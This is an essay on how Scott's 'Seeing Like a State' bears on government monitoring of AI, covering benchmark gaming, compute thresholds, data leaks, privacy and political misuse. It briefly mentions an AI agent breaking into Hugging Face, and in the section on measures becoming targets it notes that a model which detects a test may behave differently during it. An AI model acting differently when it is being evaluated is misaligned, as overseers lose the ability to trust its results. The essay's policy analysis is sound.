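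Tracing an attack would also be harder. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in but could not tell whose it was until OpenAI investigated its own systems. If someone had run an open-weight model on private computers, perhaps no company would have had matching records. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. Governments would then have to learn of such attacks mainly from the victims.

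## What harm can come from making AI easier for governments to monitor?

Most of *Seeing Like a State* is about harm that governments did after making land and people easier to record. Scott argued that a simple record leaves out much of what local people know, that officials then try to make the world match the record, and that the damage is worst where nobody can stop them. He did not want states to stop counting things.

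### A forest planted to match the records

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue their forests would yield. One method was to send assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They hammered a nail of the matching colour into each tree, then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Foresters used such counts to draw up tables of how much wood a standard tree would produce.

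The tables left out most of what villagers took from the forest, such as acorns for their pigs, resin, mushrooms and medicinal plants. These omissions did little harm while the tables only described the forest. But foresters then began to clear mixed woodland and plant Norway spruce or Scotch pine in straight rows, all of the same age. A forester who had never seen the new forest could manage it from the tables.

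The first generation of trees grew very well in soil that the old forest had enriched. Problems appeared in the second generation, up to a century later. Foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood, so the soil lost nutrients and many insects, birds and mammals disappeared. Pests spread easily among trees of a single species, and storms knocked down whole stands. Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20–30%. Foresters later tried to replace some of what they had removed by putting up nesting boxes for birds and asking schoolchildren to look after ant colonies.

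According to Scott, the worst disasters happen when a state that relies on simplified records is also very confident that it can redesign society scientifically, is willing to use force, and rules a society too weak to resist. Between 1973 and 1976, Tanzania's government moved five million people into planned villages, where it could more easily provide schools and collect taxes. Many got poor soil or lived too far from their fields to guard their crops, and crowding encouraged cholera. People limited the damage by leaving, smuggling and working slowly, which they could do because the state was fairly weak.

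*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Scott's argument to explain why the state can't govern AI well alone and why many groups should share the decisions. For example, a hospital may discover that a model misreads the abbreviations its nurses use, which no national form would cover. But the nurses can't know whether the developer has lost control of a model it uses internally. Officials need the hospital's knowledge as well as central records.

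### What Scott's critics add

The economist Brad DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, agrees with much of Scott's book but complains that it repeats Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning without giving him enough credit. Hayek had argued decades earlier that planners could never collect all the knowledge people use in their work. DeLong also asks why Scott began with German forests rather than with English farming, where systematic experiments had taught people how to rotate crops and keep soil fertile.

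Not all scientific foresters wanted rows of spruce. Henrik Hesselman, a botanist at Sweden's state forestry institute, also wanted more timber, but he argued in the 1920s that mixed forests kept the soil more fertile and that each site needed its own treatment. His work suggests that the German foresters erred by measuring too little and then applying the result everywhere.

DeLong made a different objection in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), arguing that a state that can see society clearly may abuse or bungle its power, but that it can't restrain local strongmen without that clear view. DeLong's example is the emperor Justinian, who complained in 542 that great landlords were hiring soldiers away from the frontier as their own enforcers. One such landlord, Flavius Apion, had also headed part of Justinian's administration. A tenant whose cattle had died wrote to Apion begging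 for mercy and calling himself a "wretched slave", though he was legally free. Justinian knew too little about what happened on these estates to protect the people who lived there.

A large AI developer is more like a landlord than a tenant, because it has power over the people its systems affect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its formula was simple enough for any statistician to check, but it was a trade secret. When a defendant challenged its use, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method, but it let judges keep using the program, with written warnings and a rule that the score must not decide the sentence. More disclosure would have protected defendants here.

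Henry Farrell (2008), in *Seeing Like “Seeing Like a State”*, disputes Scott's assumption that records mainly strengthen whoever is at the centre. Eighteenth-century British excise officers were powerful enough to lock up a soap maker's equipment, but lobbyists learned to use official figures against the government. Makers of gold and silver wire used statistics on poor relief to argue for the repeal of a tax on their trade. This worked because Britain had a parliament and a public that argued about numbers, and lobbyists could get the figures.

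Less government monitoring would not necessarily leave more room for local knowledge. *Markets and Metis* compares Scott with Hayek, who thought that prices let people use knowledge no planner could gather. Scott thought that capitalist markets, like states, simplify things in harmful ways. AI companies judge their models by a few scores even when no regulator asks for them.

### When a measure becomes a target

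The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalized this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks. A high score means less if the developer trained the model on the test questions, published only the best results, or tuned the model to please the people rating it.

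James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* gives an example from France, which once taxed houses by their doors and windows. An assessor could count these from the street, and larger houses usually had more of them. People responded by building houses with fewer openings, and Scott writes that rural health suffered for more than a century.

AI developers have already done something similar with tests. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second in a popular ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. But Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, and the version it released came 32nd. Researchers led by Shivalika Singh found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the launch. If 27 equally good versions were tested, and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

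Chip makers have also designed products to stay under a legal limit. The American export rules of October 2022 restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon sold China the A800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but was legal to export because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which have a similar design. In October 2023, officials dropped the data-exchange test and restricted these chips too.

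The claim that developers will shrink or disguise training runs to stay below a compute threshold is so far mostly a prediction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It also notes that adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it, so a company could change a powerful model considerably without coming near a threshold.

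Such behaviour would be hard to prove, because developers want to save computing power anyway. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be an attempt to avoid the EU's threshold or just a sensible budget. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, economists have found unusually many firms just below that size. Detecting such a cluster requires data on thousands of firms, and there are too few large AI models for the same method to work.

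Documents are the cheapest thing to adjust, as Ecuador's firms showed with their tax returns.

A regulator can make its tests harder to game by keeping some questions secret, changing them often and checking a few cases in depth, though this makes results from different years harder to compare. The regulator can also choose measures that a company can meet only by doing what the regulator wants. For example, a garage that prepares a car for a brake test has to fix the brakes. Few AI tests work this way, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it even if the developer hasn't tailored the model to the test.

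### Secrets in a government file

Companies worry that information they give a government will reach their rivals. In 2016, hackers broke into the system that American companies use to file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They stole unpublished earnings reports, and traders working with them made more than $4 million by trading on them. Insiders can also leak information. A contractor for the US tax authority leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2024.

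Model weights would be a much more valuable target. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running a frontier model takes only a few chips, so a thief would not need the developer's data centre. Nobody could prove that every stolen copy had been deleted.

Governments rarely need a copy of a model's weights to monitor it, which limits what a leak could expose. California's filings and the EU's technical file consist of documents, and evaluators who need to work with the weights can usually do so on the company's own computers. The AI Act also requires authorities to request only what they strictly need, protect it against attack and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties reduce the damage from a leak but can't rule one out. A list of a developer's training data sources or security weaknesses would be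 worth stealing even without the weights.

### The people in the data and the logs

Chat logs can contain medical questions, legal problems and confessions, and training datasets may include some of these conversations. The people who wrote them usually have no part in any dispute between a regulator and a developer, and may never learn that an official has read what they wrote.

In November 2025, an American judge ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. This would have exposed fewer people, but the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search, and without the other conversations they could not have measured how often the model reproduced their articles.

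Removing names does not always protect people. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters identified one user, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, from her searches.

People may also stop asking questions if they think the government is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed American mass surveillance in 2013. Nearly all the people who stopped reading those articles were presumably harmless. Someone who is afraid to ask a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner could lose more than someone who avoids a Wikipedia article.

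Regulators can learn a lot from aggregate data. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses AI to group conversations by topic and hides any group that is too small. An official could learn from Clio's summaries that many people ask a model for medical advice, without reading anyone's messages. But a system that hides every group with fewer than 1,000 users would also hide three people planning an attack. To find them, a regulator could order a targeted search of the logs, but it would then have to check that the search worked.

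### Small developers and open projects

Paperwork costs a small developer proportionately more. If documenting a model takes 500 hours at $100 an hour, the cost is $50,000. That is 0.4% of what a company spends on computing if its computing bill is $12.5 million, but it may exceed a volunteer project's whole budget. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) reports that the Act's documentation rules require a combination of legal and technical knowledge that few programmers or lawyers have. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) finds the burden especially significant for small companies and individual developers, some of whom now rely on software that is supposed to identify their duties.

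Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold searched more than four million project descriptions on Hugging Face, along with discussions and records of changes, for mentions of the AI Act (*Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). They found just over 1,500 items that mentioned it. Developers who discussed compliance mostly wrote about who was responsible for it, such as the user, rather than how they had achieved it. Some stated that the Act did not apply to their model.

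Silence suggests that many developers have not changed their documentation much, but it doesn't prove that they broke the law, because most small models probably fall outside the rules for general-purpose AI. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face to provide templates and automated checks, which would spare each project from working out the rules alone. A person would still have to read the results. In the researchers' own search, about 1,400 matches for the abbreviation "AIA" were false alarms, many of them because it is also the code for a language called Arosi.

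The simplest remedy is to exempt small developers, as compute thresholds already do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that lawmakers worried about barriers to competition could use a threshold based on a model's cost to regulate only expensive models. The report recommends choosing thresholds that fit the purpose of each rule. For a rule about how widely a fault could spread, the number of users might be a better guide than cost. Earlier research that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face but only 7.9% of those with no downloads. A threshold based on downloads would therefore mostly affect projects that already document their datasets.

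Each exemption also leaves officials unable to see some AI systems. A small team can distil a capable model from a larger one, and a hobbyist's model can become popular in a week. But small open projects have produced some of the best training data summaries in the EU, so a short form covering facts they already know need not drive them away.

### From safety checks to political control

China's government uses inspection to control what AI models say. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Pre-launch tests enforce these rules along with others on discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct, so the same procedure checks for political dissent and for harms that most governments would want to prevent.

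The 2024 technical standard was also designed to prevent companies from passing by making their models refuse every sensitive question. It required one set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and another set of at least 500 that it should answer, with a refusal rate of at most 5%. The second set had to include questions about China's political system and history, so companies had to teach their chatbots which political questions to answer rather than have them refuse them all.

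These controls can affect users in other countries when a Chinese developer releases a model there. In 2025, CAISI, a US government institute, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI chose the questions, and its government is a rival of China's, but many users had already found that DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

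An elected official can also use a demand for information as political pressure. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to produce a ranking. Bailey suggested that the rankings might be a deceptive business practice and asked the companies for internal records.

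Supporters of monitoring can point out that Bailey used a consumer protection law and answers that anyone could get from a public chatbot, so he did not need an AI register or a safety law. China's controls come from its content laws and its lack of independent courts, and a register of training compute would not create either. This reply is strong for registers that record only technical facts, but weaker for a system that can switch a model off, as in Hadfield's proposal. An official who could suspend a model's registration would not have to censor anything openly, because a developer might change a few political answers to avoid suspension.

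Records can also outlast the government that collected them. Scott describes a map that Amsterdam's statistics office made in May 1941, under German occupation, to show where the city's Jews lived. The map and lists of residents helped the occupiers round up and eventually deport 65,000 Jews. Scott notes that the same information could have been used to feed them. A hostile government could learn much more about people from chat logs than from an address list.

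### What each safeguard gives up

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it gives up in verification |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Leaks to rivals and the public | Outsiders can't notice false or missing information |
| Purpose limits | Use of the records for censorship or unrelated investigations | Officials may have to ignore evidence of other offences |
| Inspection on the developer's premises | Theft from government computers | Inspectors depend on the company's machines, and may be unable to repeat a check later |
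| Independent intermediaries | Officials reading secrets and private chats | Officials see a conclusion without the evidence for it |
| Judicial review | Arbitrary or politically motivated demands | Time, during which the company may change the model or lose its logs |

Confidentiality protects officials, as well as companies, from scrutiny. Farrell's wire makers could argue with the government because they had its figures, but nobody outside an agency could use a secret file to show that the agency had overlooked a danger or treated one developer more harshly than another. Governments can partly make up for this by publishing which companies have filed, which questions they left blank and how many filings officials have checked.

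Legislatures can repeal or suspend laws that limit the purposes for which a government may use data. In 1942, the US Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the Census Bureau helped the army locate Japanese Americans, whom the government then interned. Deleting records is safer than promising not to misuse them, but an auditor can't return to a deleted dataset when someone makes a new complaint.

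Combining on-site inspection with a cryptographic commitment can reduce how much data the government has to hold. The agency keeps only a short code, computed from the dataset and useless to a thief, while the developer keeps the dataset for later checks. Inspectors should also keep their own notes and results, since publishers searching OpenAI's data lost part of their work when the company's engineers erased it.

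Intermediaries such as the private regulators that Hadfield proposes could examine a model and tell the government only whether it met the required standard. Officials would have to repeat some of this work to find out whether the intermediaries are too lenient, and that would require access to the same secrets. They could limit the exposure by rechecking a small random sample.

Rival governments have the hardest choice because neither trusts the other's inspectors. Barnett expects that governments that distrust limited monitoring of chips may demand to see every task the chips perform or, as a last resort, insist that the chips be switched off, with foreign inspectors checking that they have no power. Switching the chips off reveals no data, but the owner can't use them.

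Courts can protect a company from a hostile official without giving it advance warning of every inspection. In 1975, Bill Barlow, who ran a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho, refused to let a federal safety inspector in without a warrant. The US Supreme Court sided with him in 1978, but ruled that the agency could get a warrant without evidence of a violation if it showed that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. An AI agency could select developers for inspection in the same way, and a judge could check that it had followed its plan. If it inspected every leading developer each year, officials could not abuse the power to choose targets.
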